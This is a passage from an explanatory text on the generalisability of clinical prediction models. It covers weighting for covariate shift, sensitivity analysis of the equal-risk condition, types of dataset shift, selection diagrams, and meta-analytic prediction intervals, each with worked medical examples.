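Suppose there are 1,000 source patients and 500 target patients, divided as in the table. There are 800 low-risk patients in the source data and 200 in the target data, so their weight is 200/800 = 0.25. There are 200 high-risk patients in the source data and 300 in the target data, so their weight is 300/200 = 1.5. The estimate is (800 × 0.25 × 0.05 + 200 × 1.5 × 0.20) / 500 = 0.14. These weights are half those in the table because the target sample is half the size of the source sample, and dividing by 500 instead of 1,000 corrects for this.

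The estimate also depends on whether the target population contains the source population. Suppose that the 1,000 source patients are part of a cohort of 1,500 who together represent the target population. Steingrimsson and colleagues (2021) call this a nested design, and it can arise when researchers link a study to a larger set of health records. The weight is now the inverse of the probability of being in the source data, which is 1,000/800 = 1.25 for low-risk patients and 500/200 = 2.5 for high-risk patients. The estimate becomes (800 × 1.25 × 0.05 + 200 × 2.5 × 0.20) / 1,500 = 0.10. This differs from the earlier estimate of 0.14 only because the target population has changed, and each estimate is correct for its own target population.

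Steingrimsson and colleagues (2021) tested the method on simulated data in which outcomes became more variable as a covariate increased, and patients with high values were more common in the target population. Averaged over 10,000 simulations, a correctly specified model had a mean squared error of 22.5 in the source data and 45.8 in the target population, and the weighted estimate of the target error was also 45.8. A model that left out part of the true relation had an error of 34.5 in the source data and 66.3 in the target population, and the weighted estimate again matched the target error. These tests favoured the method because both conditions held by design and the model for the weights was correct.

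Researchers can also use the weights to fit a model for the target population. In the same simulations, weighting lowered the incomplete model's target error from 66.3 to 58.0. It did not improve the correctly specified model, whose error was 45.8 without weights and 46.2 with them. Even without weighting, a correctly specified model can capture the relation that both populations share. An incomplete model can only approximate that relation, and weighting improves the approximation for the kinds of patients who are common in the target population.

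Results with real patients are mixed. Ploddi and colleagues describe a study of sepsis detection in which weighted fitting consistently improved discrimination in the target population, though not always the Brier score. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, models developed at one site generally predicted readmission at other sites less well than those sites' own models did, and adjusting for differences in the predictors helped little. One explanation is that patients with the same recorded characteristics had different risks of readmission at different sites. In that case the equal-risk condition would fail, and no weights based on those characteristics could correct for this.

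### When the equal-risk condition may not hold

The equal-risk condition concerns the outcomes of similar patients in the two populations, so researchers can test it only with outcomes from the target population. They use this method because they lack those outcomes; with enough of them, they could validate the model directly. They therefore have to judge whether the covariates capture every relevant difference between the two populations.

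Outcomes from several source populations allow a partial check of the assumptions used to estimate performance in the target population. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, suggest using each study separately to estimate performance in the same target population. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one assumption is wrong, though the data do not show which. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, since all the studies could differ from the target population in the same way.

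Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, respond by asking how much the answer would change if the condition were false. They use an exponential tilt, which for a yes-or-no outcome multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor:

odds in the target population = e^η × odds in the source population, for patients with the same covariates

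When η is 0, the equal-risk condition holds. A positive η means target patients have a higher risk than source patients with the same covariates, and a negative η means they have a lower risk. Researchers cannot estimate η from the covariates and source outcomes alone, so they calculate the model's performance for a range of values.

In the example above, suppose that the model predicts a risk of 5.3% for every low-risk patient and 27.6% for every high-risk patient, and that both figures are correct in the source population. This produces the Brier scores of 0.05 and 0.20. The estimate for the target population then depends on η as follows:

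| Odds in the target population | η | Target patients who have the outcome | Brier score in the target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half those in the source | −0.69 | 11% | 0.10 |
| Equal to those in the source | 0 | 19% | 0.14 |
| Twice those in the source | 0.69 | 30% | 0.20 |

All three rows fit the available data equally well, because the source outcomes and the target covariates are the same in each. A hospital without outcomes for individual patients may still know roughly how common the outcome is, and it could then use the third column to choose between the rows. If about 30% of its patients have the outcome, the relevant Brier score is about 0.20. Steingrimsson and colleagues (2023) recommend using this kind of knowledge to choose the range of η.

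They applied the method to the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which followed both patients who agreed to have their treatment randomly assigned and patients who declined. The source population was 430 patients who had declined and had surgery, and the target population was the trial patients assigned to surgery. The researchers fitted a model for death within ten years on about half of the source patients and used the others to estimate its performance. Of the patients who had declined, 18.6% died within ten years. The researchers let the figure for the target population vary from half of this to double, which corresponds to η from −0.95 to 1.25. The estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. A score of 0.27 is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving everyone a risk of 50%, so we can learn little from the analysis about how well the model would perform without better knowledge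 of the death rate.

The exponential tilt also covers only one kind of violation, in which everyone's odds are multiplied by the same factor. This is equivalent to changing the intercept of a logistic model, as in the example of a second hospital where the true T-MACS intercept was higher by 0.5. If sweating were a weaker sign of a heart attack in the target population, the factor would differ between patients who sweat and those who do not, and no single value of η would describe the change. Knowing how common the outcome is does not solve this problem, because a higher risk in some patients can offset a lower risk in others.

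*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) adds conditions under which researchers can estimate a tilt from the data instead of trying a range of values. This gives a single answer, but the answer depends on the added conditions.

### Extension to the c-statistic

Weighting the Brier score is simple because each patient has their own squared error, but the c-statistic compares pairs of patients. Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, extended the approach to this measure. The weight of a pair is the product of the two patients' weights:

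target c-statistic = total weight of correctly ordered pairs / total weight of all pairs

In the earlier example, the c-statistic was 0.75 for two patients with a disease, at predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and two without it, at 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose that the patients at 0.8 and 0.5 belong to the high-risk group and have a weight of 3, and that the other two have a weight of 0.5. The weight of a pair is the product of its patients' weights, which is 9 for the pair at 0.8 and 0.5, 0.25 for the pair at 0.4 and 0.1, and 1.5 for both the pair at 0.8 and 0.1 and the wrongly ordered pair at 0.4 and 0.5. The c-statistic in the target population is therefore 10.75 / 12.25 = 0.88. It is higher because the pairs that the model orders correctly are more common in the target population, although the model's predictions are the same.

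Li and colleagues used the method to estimate how a lung cancer model developed in an American screening trial would perform in the general population. Steingrimsson and colleagues (2024) later combined data from two screening trials. Their target population was everyone in the United States who met the entry criteria of one of the trials, which admitted heavy smokers and recent ex-smokers aged 55 to 74. A national health survey supplied the covariates of 219 such people, who represented about 8.5 million. The people in the survey sample were less healthy than the trial participants. For example, 28% had a history of heart disease or heart attack, compared with 12% and 13% in the two trials.

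Steingrimsson and colleagues (2024) calculated the target estimates in three ways. One was weighting. Another was to model the risk of cancer in the trials, apply that model to the people in the survey, and calculate how well the prediction model would perform if those risks were right. The third combined the two and is called doubly robust, because with enough data it gives the right answer if either the weights or the risk model is correct. It still needs the equal-risk condition. The doubly robust estimates were:

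| Measure | Trial participants | Target population |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.700 | 0.689 |
| Brier score | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| Sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Specificity | 0.67 | 0.41 |

The c-statistic hardly changed, but the other measures did. At the threshold chosen in the development data, the model would flag 59% of the people in the target population who do not develop lung cancer, compared with 33% in the trials. A validator who looked only at the c-statistic would conclude that the model transports well, but a screening service that had to examine everyone the model flagged might not.

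These estimates assume that trial participants and other people with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk of lung cancer. Trial volunteers are often healthier than other eligible people. The analysis adjusts for smoking, education and several illnesses, but if volunteers are also healthier in ways that the survey did not record, the true risks in the target population are higher than the analysis assumes. The assumption cannot be checked in the survey data, which contain no lung cancer outcomes, and the analysis does not vary η to show how much the estimates depend on it.

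## Definitions based on stable relations between predictors and outcome

Researchers in machine learning and causal inference have defined a model as generalising when the relation it has learned between predictors and outcome also holds in the new data. This definition is close to the equal-risk condition.

Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, write this in symbols. X stands for a patient's predictor values and Y for the outcome, so P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome among patients with those predictor values. Pm(Y | X) is the model's estimate of that probability. The model fails to generalise if, in the external data:

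Pm(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X)

For example, T-MACS does not generalise to a hospital where 2.1% of patients with a predicted risk of 1.3% have an acute coronary syndrome. Wan and colleagues allow for differences due to chance. In a simulation, they trained models on 10,000 patients and tested them on 1,000 datasets from the same distribution, and the errors still varied between datasets.

This definition can contradict the one based on maintained performance. In the earlier example with low-risk and high-risk patients, the Brier score was worse in the target population although the predicted risks were still correct. The model therefore generalises under Wan and colleagues' definition but not under Ploddi and colleagues'. The reverse is true of a model that is equally badly calibrated in two hospitals.

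### Three kinds of dataset shift

Machine-learning researchers use "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions P(X, Y) of the development data and the new data. P(X, Y) is the probability that a patient has predictor values X and outcome Y, and there are two ways to split it into factors:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define three kinds of shift by the factor that changes.

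| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y \| X) | A second emergency department sees patients with more abnormal ECGs, but patients with the same findings have the same risk in both departments |
| Prior probability shift | P(Y) | P(X \| Y) | Flu becomes more common among a clinic's patients, but causes the same symptoms as before |
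| Concept shift | P(Y \| X) | P(X) | After mass vaccination, covid-19 patients with the same symptoms and scans have a lower risk of severe disease |

Which factors are relevant depends on whether the predictors cause the outcome or the outcome causes the predictors. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for the first kind of problem and prior probability shift for the second. They give medical diagnosis as a typical example of the second kind, for which they define concept shift as a change in P(X | Y) while P(Y) stays the same. Wan and colleagues assume that predictors cause the outcome and call the reverse less relevant to clinical models. That assumption is hard to defend for diagnostic models. In T-MACS, for example, damaged heart muscle releases the troponin that the model uses as a predictor.

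If a model's risks are correct, they stay correct after a covariate shift. After a prior probability shift they do not, because P(Y | X) changes when P(Y) does. Bayes' theorem gives the correction, which *Shift Happens* (2021) describes as a way of adjusting a classifier's predictions:

new odds for a patient = old odds × (odds of the outcome in the new population / odds in the development population)

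If flu rises from 10% to 20% of a clinic's patients, the odds of flu rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and a patient whose predicted risk was 30% now has a risk of 49%. The factor is the same for every patient, as in the exponential tilt, so a clinic that knows the new frequency of flu can correct the model by changing its intercept. Wan and colleagues warn that clinics rarely know this frequency accurately.

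Like "transportability", the names of the shifts mean different things in different papers. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found an earlier paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y | X), the opposite of the usual meaning. Wan and colleagues use "covariate shift" for any change in P(X) and "prior probability shift" for any change in P(Y), whatever happens to the other factors. They also write that earlier researchers required P(Y | X) to stay the same under prior probability shift, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues require P(X | Y) to stay the same. As *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out, P(Y | X) can change.

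For example, Wan and colleagues class the move of the thrombosis model from hospital to general practice as a prior probability shift, because fewer patients in general practice have a clot. But the model's sensitivity also fell, and sensitivity depends only on patients who have a clot. Those patients must have differed between the two settings, so P(X | Y) changed and the move does not meet the strict definition of prior probability shift.

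None of the three strict definitions covers shifts in which both factors change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such shifts rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* finds no reason to think they are rare, and the thrombosis example supports this.

Whether a concept shift has occurred also depends on which predictors the model includes. Wan and colleagues describe a study of sleep apnoea in which researchers selected people from the general population who matched sleep-clinic patients on every measured characteristic. Predictive performance still differed between the two groups, because doctors had referred the clinic patients partly for unrecorded reasons. If the model had included those reasons, P(Y | X) might have been the same in both groups.

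Another limit is that the change in P(Y | X) is not well defined when the overlap condition fails, as *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) proves. The condition fails for 80-year-olds, for example, if the development data come from UK Biobank. The criterion of Wan and colleagues still works in this case, because a model will predict a risk for an 80-year-old and researchers can compare it with the truth.

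### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use a selection diagram to represent why probabilities differ between two populations. This is a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to their effects, with added square nodes labelled S. Each square points to a variable whose causes may work differently in the two populations. If no square points to a variable, the researchers are assuming that the same mechanism produces it in both.

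In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect of the treatment in New York, where people are older. A square points to age but not to the outcome, so people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. The researchers can then combine the trial results with New York's age distribution:

risk under treatment in New York = sum over age groups of (risk under treatment in the Los Angeles trial × share of the group in New York)

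Suppose the risk under treatment is 10% for younger people and 30% for older people, and that younger people make up 70% of Los Angeles and 40% of New York. The overall risk under treatment is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16% in Los Angeles and 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22% in New York.

Pearl and Bareinboim call a relation transportable if researchers can use the diagram, trial and observational data from the old population, and observational data from the new one to compute a unique value for it in the new population. The overall risk is therefore transportable, although it is 16% in one city and 22% in the other. They call a relation directly transportable if its value is also the same in both populations, as it is for the risks within each age group, and trivially transportable if data from the new population alone are enough to compute it.

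The same reasoning applies to predictions. In the flu example, the clinic can compute the correct risk of 49% from the old model and the new frequency of flu, so P(Y | X) is transportable in this sense. The unchanged model still predicts 30%, so it would count as poorly transportable under the clinical definition. After a concept shift, Wan and colleagues consider the relation only trivially transportable, because the clinic would have to learn it again from the predictors and outcomes of its own patients.

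Pearl and Bareinboim also show why researchers cannot draw the diagram from data alone. Suppose that nobody recorded age in either city, but the researchers know that the cities differ in language proficiency, which is related to age and has no effect on the outcome. If New Yorkers learn the language earlier in life and the age distributions are the same, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged. If proficiency differs because New Yorkers are older, the researchers may have to reweight the result. Both explanations fit the recorded data equally well, so researchers need outside knowledge to choose between them.

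### Accuracy at home and stability elsewhere

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, use selection diagrams to build models that do not rely on relations likely to change. Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, but the data do not record who smokes. Since prescribing habits vary between hospitals, the selection diagram has a square pointing to aspirin use.

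An ordinary model learns to use aspirin as a sign of smoking, which will distort its predictions in a hospital with different prescribing habits. Removing aspirin from the model does not solve the problem, because aspirin relieves some patients' pain and so the link between pain and cancer also depends on who takes it. The only ordinary model that is certain to be stable has no predictors and gives everyone the average risk.

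The graph surgery estimator instead removes the arrows that point to aspirin use in the diagram, as if people took aspirin regardless of whether they smoked. It then needs only relations that are the same everywhere:

risk of cancer, given pain and aspirin use ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin use)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The same calculation for patients without cancer gives a second number, and dividing each number by the sum of the two turns them into probabilities.

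Suppose that half of all patients smoke, and that 9% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer, which is 5% overall. Among patients who take aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, graph surgery gives a risk of 0.05 × 0.4 / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 17.4%. The true risk depends on the hospital:

| Hospital | Smokers on aspirin | Non-smokers on aspirin | True risk | Ordinary model | Graph surgery |
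|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development hospital | 80% | 20% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 17.4% |
| Second hospital | 50% | 50% | 17.4% | 24.2% | 17.4% |
| Third hospital | 20% | 80% | 9.6% | 24.2% | 17.4% |

The ordinary model's prediction is exactly right in the development hospital but almost 15 percentage points too high in the third. The graph surgery prediction is about 7 points too low in the development hospital and 8 points too high in the third, so its largest error is much smaller. But it is correct only in the second hospital, where aspirin use is unrelated to smoking. A prediction can therefore be stable across hospitals and still fail to generalise by Wan and colleagues' definition.

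Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations of this example. Ordinary regression had the lowest error in and near the development settings, but its error grew quickly as prescribing became less like that in those settings. Graph surgery's error stayed low, and was lower than that of a stable model with no predictors.

Their test on real data was less convincing and did not involve patients. They predicted bicycle rentals from the weather in a season that the model had not seen. Graph surgery had a lower error than ordinary regression in four of eight tests. At best, its error was 29.9 compared with 32.2 for regression, and at worst it was 54.8 compared with 47.7. The true diagram was unknown, and a user who draws the wrong one may get a less accurate model without the intended stability. Hidden variables can also make the calculation impossible. Ploddi and colleagues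 report that developers of clinical models rarely use causal methods of this kind, perhaps because few developers know about them.

### Worst-case loss and the transfer gap

One measure that follows from this view is worst-case loss, a model's average error in the setting where that error is largest. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and across all the settings the diagram allows, no model has a lower worst-case loss than the one graph surgery produces.

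The result depends on which settings are considered possible. The diagram allows for a hospital where every non-smoker takes aspirin and no smoker does, and the patient in the example would have a risk of only 3.9% there. A developer who thinks such a hospital implausible may prefer a method that protects only against shifts up to a certain size, which usually loses less accuracy in the development setting.

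The other measure is the gap in performance between a transferred model and one trained locally, which Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) call the transfer loss in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*. They train one model on patients from elsewhere and another on local patients, test both on the same local patients, and take the absolute difference in their c-index, a version of the c-statistic for survival times. Comparing with a local model matters because outcomes may be harder to predict in some places, which affects both models.

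A model with a small gap can still be poor, since the local model may be equally poor. Because the gap is an absolute difference, a transferred model that outperforms the local one also has a transfer loss. Like the c-statistic, the c-index ignores calibration, so the gap can be zero even if every predicted risk is too low. Measuring the gap also requires enough local patients with known outcomes to train a second model.

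### Different patients or different instruments

A change in measurement is the hardest case for this view. Suppose patients at a second hospital have troponin results that are 5 units higher on average. If their hearts are in worse condition, this may be a covariate shift, in which case the risks from T-MACS remain correct. If the hospital's analyser reads 5 units too high, a patient with no signs and a true level of 5 gets a result of 10. T-MACS then gives a risk of 2.0% instead of 1.3%, just enough to move the patient out of the lowest risk band. The same result now corresponds to a lower risk than before, so P(Y | X) has changed. The distribution of results could look the same in both cases, but only the analyser error needs a correction.

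Wan and colleagues call a change in measurement a domain shift. In their diagram, the square points to the measuring device, which affects the recorded value but not the patient's true value. Researchers can still recover the relation between the recorded values and the outcome if they know from the records which device staff used and can estimate its error.

Many records lack such details. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* tested a model that predicts hospital stays of more than four days on data from another hospital, where it was less accurate. The hospitals differed in the operations they performed and in how they processed blood pressure readings. One data dictionary did not state when the count of days began or how staff rounded it, so the outcome may also have been defined differently. The study could not determine how much of the loss of accuracy came from each difference.

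Similar distributions in two datasets do not rule out a shift, because differences in how the datasets came about can cancel out. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the values and also checking who was eligible, how researchers selected patients, how staff measured each variable and why data are missing.

In intensive care, staff test patients more often when they are worried about them, so a model can use the number and timing of tests as predictors. Like aspirin in the lung cancer example, these patterns reflect both the patient's condition and local habits. Jeanselme and colleagues define a "clinical presence shift" as a change in what staff measure and when, while the patients and their true risks stay the same. Such a shift can change both P(X) and P(Y | X) in the recorded data.

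Jeanselme and colleagues studied 31,692 intensive-care patients at one hospital, using 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict survival. They trained models on patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on weekend patients, among whom those who went on to do well had fewer tests. They conclude that leaving out observation patterns, which developers often do in the hope that a model will transfer better, harms transfer. The evidence for this is weak. Their own model, which also learns to predict the next test, had an average transfer loss of 0.011, against 0.015 or 0.016 for models that didn't use the patterns. The standard deviations were about 0.01, and two other models that used the patterns had losses of 0.017 and 0.020. Weekend patients also had worse outcomes overall, so the observation process may not have been the only difference.

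Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested transfer between hospitals. Pike trained models to predict death in hospital using the first 48 hours of records from 7,762 patients at a single institution. He tested them on 21,682 later patients there and on 43,878 patients at 204 hospitals. The c-statistics were:

| Information in the model | Same institution, later patients | 204 hospitals |
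|---|---|---|
| Mainly the latest measurements | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| The above, plus trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| The above, plus observation patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in patients' measurements improved prediction in both places, while observation patterns clearly helped only at the original institution. When Pike trained the models on the 204-hospital database instead, observation patterns improved predictions in hospitals left out of training and at the original institution. This was still true when he cut the training data to 7,762 patients. He suggests that exposure to varied measurement practices may matter more than the number of patients, but notes that the databases also differ in other ways.

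Pike also isolated the effect of measurement by deleting part of the same patients' records, which left the patients and their outcomes unchanged. With all the measurements, models trained within the multi-hospital database predicted better if they included observation patterns. With half of the measurements, this advantage had almost disappeared, and with a quarter, the patterns made predictions worse. Retraining on similarly thinned records restored the advantage but made the models less accurate on complete records. Random deletion only roughly imitates another hospital's habits, because staff decide when to measure according to how ill the patient is.

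## Generalisability as the spread of performance across settings

A single c-statistic for 204 hospitals together, like those in Pike's results, does not show how much performance differs between hospitals. The differences can be large. *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) found 94 external validations of the logistic version of EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model. Its c-statistic ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than chance, to 0.90, so a reader of only one validation could have concluded that the model was excellent or that it was useless.

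Some researchers define generalisability as the distribution of a model's performance across many settings, with an average and a spread. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, write that a good model performs satisfactorily on average, with little or no variation between populations. On this view, one external validation is a single draw from the distribution, so it gives a rough idea of the average and no information about the spread.

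Unlike some other definitions, this one does not require researchers to decide how closely two populations are related or to assume that any probability stays the same. But it requires data from many settings, and the spread alone does not explain why performance varies.

### The average and the prediction interval

The usual method is random-effects meta-analysis, which combines results from several hospitals or studies. It assumes that the model has a different true c-statistic in each hospital, and that each validation measures it with some error:

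observed c-statistic in a hospital = true c-statistic in that hospital + sampling error

true c-statistics ~ normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ

Sampling error shrinks as a hospital contributes more patients, but the between-hospital standard deviation τ does not, because it describes real differences in performance. To estimate the mean performance μ, researchers weight each hospital by 1 / (s² + τ²), where s is the standard error of its result. When τ is large relative to s, a small hospital counts almost as much as a big one.

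Suppose that researchers validate a model in 10 hospitals and find a mean c-statistic of 0.75, with a standard error of 0.015 and a between-hospital standard deviation of 0.04. They can calculate two intervals:

95% confidence interval = 0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.015 = 0.72 to 0.78

95% prediction interval = 0.75 ± 2.31 × √(0.04² + 0.015²) = 0.65 to 0.85

The confidence interval is for the average c-statistic over all such hospitals, and the prediction interval is for the true c-statistic in an eleventh hospital. The multiplier of 2.31 comes from a t-distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom, where N is the number of hospitals. It is larger than 1.96 because 10 hospitals give an uncertain estimate of τ.

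Adding hospitals narrows the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 100 hospitals of the same kind, the confidence interval would be about 0.74 to 0.76, but the prediction interval would still be 0.67 to 0.83. Reporting only the confidence interval can make a model look much more dependable than it is.

In practice, researchers usually work on the logit scale. They replace each c-statistic c by the logarithm of c / (1 − c), pool the results and convert them back. *Prediction of incident atrial fibrillation in community-based electronic health records*, a review of models for a heart rhythm disorder, explains that c-statistics often have a skewed distribution across studies. The conversion also keeps the interval below 1. In the example, it moves the prediction interval slightly, to about 0.64 to 0.84. For the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, researchers use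 the log scale, on which ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally far from a ratio of 1.

The method works badly with few hospitals. With three, the multiplier would be 12.7, and the same mean, standard error and τ would give an impossible interval from 0.21 to 1.29. De Jong, Moons and colleagues (2021) warn in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* that no current method estimates the spread reliably from fewer than 10 hospitals or studies. Some reviewers therefore use Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions about the likely size of the spread. *Community-based prediction models of cardiovascular events, acute exacerbations and all-cause mortality*, a review of models for people with chronic lung disease, uses them for any model with at least three validation cohorts. With so few cohorts, the width of the interval depends heavily on the prior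 assumptions.

### The chance that a new setting meets a standard

A hospital considering a model may care less about the interval than about the chance that the model will perform well enough there, which can be calculated from the same distribution. In the example, the model's true c-statistic at a new hospital has about an 86% chance of being at least 0.70 and about a 14% chance of being at least 0.80.

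A sensible standard also covers calibration. Multiplying the probability of an acceptable c-statistic by that of an acceptable calibration slope would not give the probability of both, because the two measures tend to rise and fall together. Snell and colleagues therefore pool all the measures in one multivariate meta-analysis that also estimates their correlations. They then calculate the probability that a new population has both a c-statistic of at least 0.7 and a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1.

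They applied this to a model for death after breast cancer, using 7,435 women in cohorts from eight countries. The average c-statistic was 0.71 throughout. They compared three ways of choosing the baseline risk for a country that had not contributed to the model:

| Baseline risk used in the new country | Average calibration slope | 95% prediction interval for the slope | Chance of meeting the standard |
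|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the new country's own patients | 1.00 | 0.93 to 1.08 | 67% |
| Average of the development countries | 0.99 | 0.41 to 1.58 | 22% |
| Taken from the nearest development country | 0.96 | 0.15 to 1.78 | 15% |

The average slope is close to the ideal value of 1 in every row, so the averages give no reason to prefer one approach. The prediction intervals, however, show that without local data the model could be badly calibrated in a new country. Much of this spread came from one country where risk changed over time in an unusual way. When Snell and colleagues left that country out, the chance of meeting the standard with an average baseline risk rose from 22% to 32%.

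Snell and colleagues' other example is a simple model for deep vein thrombosis based on 10,002 patients in 12 studies. With an average intercept, the predicted number of cases in a new study could be anywhere from 59% too low to 154% too high. Estimating the intercept in the new study removed almost all of this variation. The chance of meeting the standard was still only 3%, because the average c-statistic was 0.69 and the slope still varied. Relaxing the standard to a c-statistic of 0.65 and a slope between 0.8 and 1.2 raised the chance to 73%. These probabilities are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers fix the standard in advance, as Snell and colleagues recommend.

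The probabilities also depend on the assumptions that the new setting resembles the ones already studied and that true performance follows a normal distribution across settings. Data from ten teaching hospitals in one country provide little basis for predicting performance in a rural clinic in another.

Baseline risk is often the part of a model that varies most between settings. Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of prediction models*, studied 14,857 patients admitted with heart failure to 90 hospitals in Ontario. They calculated the risk of death within a year for a reference patient with average measurements and none of the other recorded conditions. In 95% of hospitals this risk lay between 17% and 29%. The effects of individual predictors varied much less. Of the nine predictors that Austin and colleagues could test, only the effect of low blood sodium clearly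 differed between hospitals.

Researchers can also put a prediction interval around a whole calibration curve. Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025), in *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, did this for a version of the ADNEX ovarian tumour model that omits one blood test. They had 2,489 patients in 14 centres or groups of small centres, where the share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72%. One of their methods fits a curve in each centre, then pools the curves at 100 values of predicted risk. The interval at each value gives the range of observed frequencies to expect in a new centre. They recommend this method, fitted with splines (a type of smooth curve), for estimating the average curve and the interval. In the simulations in the paper's 2025 preprint, the method's 95% prediction intervals contained the true risk 95%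 of the time on average, but less often at very low and very high predicted risks.

### Internal-external cross-validation

Developers who have data from many hospitals can estimate the spread before they publish a model. Such data are common. Barreñada and colleagues report that 64% of the models in one large registry that date from after 2000 used data from several centres. The method is internal-external cross-validation, and it has five steps:

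1. Set aside all the patients from one hospital.
2. Build the model on the remaining hospitals, repeating every step, including the selection of predictors.
3. Apply this model to the hospital set aside and measure its discrimination and calibration there.
4. Repeat for every hospital, so that each is left out once.
5. Pool the results in a random-effects meta-analysis, and look at the prediction intervals as well as the averages.

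If the results are good enough, the developer fits the final model to all the data. Collins and colleagues recommend this approach over reserving a few hospitals for validation, because every patient contributes to the final model and the developer gets one external test per hospital instead of one in total.

Bootstrapping within pooled data, a common form of internal validation, does not show how a model's performance varies between centres. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* describes a model for medication discrepancies in 328 dialysis patients at four centres. Its c-statistic was 0.70 after bootstrap correction for optimism. When the developers left out one centre at a time, the c-statistic was 0.60 for all the predictions together and ranged from 0.46 to 0.79 between centres. Each centre had 100 patients or fewer, so some of that range is due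 to chance.

The spread can also differ between performance measures. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reports an internal-external cross-validation by hospital. I², the share of the variation between results that is due to real differences rather than chance, was 0% for the c-statistic and calibration slope but 83% for calibration-in-the-large. Most of the variation in calibration-in-the-large came from one hospital with few patients.

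de Jong and colleagues give a more detailed example, again for deep vein thrombosis, with 10,014 patients in 11 studies. The model used a history of cancer, a difference in calf size and recent surgery. Averaged over the left-out studies, calibration looked almost perfect, with a slope of 1.00 and a calibration intercept of 0.03. But the prediction interval for the intercept ran from −1.22 to 1.27. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, this means that the real risk in a new study could be as low as 7% or as high as 47%.

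### Choosing predictors for stable performance

After a result like this, a developer might change the predictors and try again, but repeated attempts are slow and involve arbitrary choices. de Jong and colleagues turned the process into a procedure called stepwise internal-external cross-validation. It starts from a simple model and tries adding each candidate predictor in turn. For each one, it runs a full internal-external cross-validation and calculates a score:

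score = λ × average error + (1 − λ) × between-study standard deviation of the error

The error is the Brier score in the studies left out. The procedure keeps the predictor that gives the lowest combined score for average accuracy and stability, then tries adding the remaining ones, and stops when no addition lowers the score. The developer chooses λ in advance. The score depends only on average accuracy when λ is 1 and only on stability when λ is 0.

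Suppose adding a blood test would give an average Brier score of 0.120 with a standard deviation of 0.030 between studies, and adding age would give 0.125 with a standard deviation of 0.010. If λ is 1, the procedure selects the blood test. If λ is ½, the combined scores are 0.075 for the blood test and 0.0675 for age, so it selects age. The penalty applies to any predictor that makes the model's accuracy vary between studies, whatever the reason.

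The benefit in real data was modest. In the thrombosis data, de Jong and colleagues kept the three original predictors and offered the procedure ten more terms. The results, with 95% prediction intervals in brackets, were:

| Choice of predictors | c-statistic | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three only | 0.68 (0.60 to 0.75) | 1.00 (0.53 to 1.46) | 0.03 (−1.22 to 1.27) |
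| Lowest average error | 0.81 (0.70 to 0.89) | 0.92 (0.59 to 1.26) | −0.06 (−1.47 to 1.35) |
| Average error and spread weighted equally | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.88) | 0.85 (0.48 to 1.22) | 0.16 (−1.27 to 1.60) |

Penalising instability made the c-statistic slightly more consistent, but the calibration slope was worse on average and no more stable. Every version of the procedure selected D-dimer, a blood test for clot breakdown products. It greatly improved discrimination, even though the studies had measured it by different methods and its coefficient varied between them. The calibration intercept varied more with D-dimer in the model. De Jong and colleagues conclude that hospitals would still have to adjust the intercept locally.

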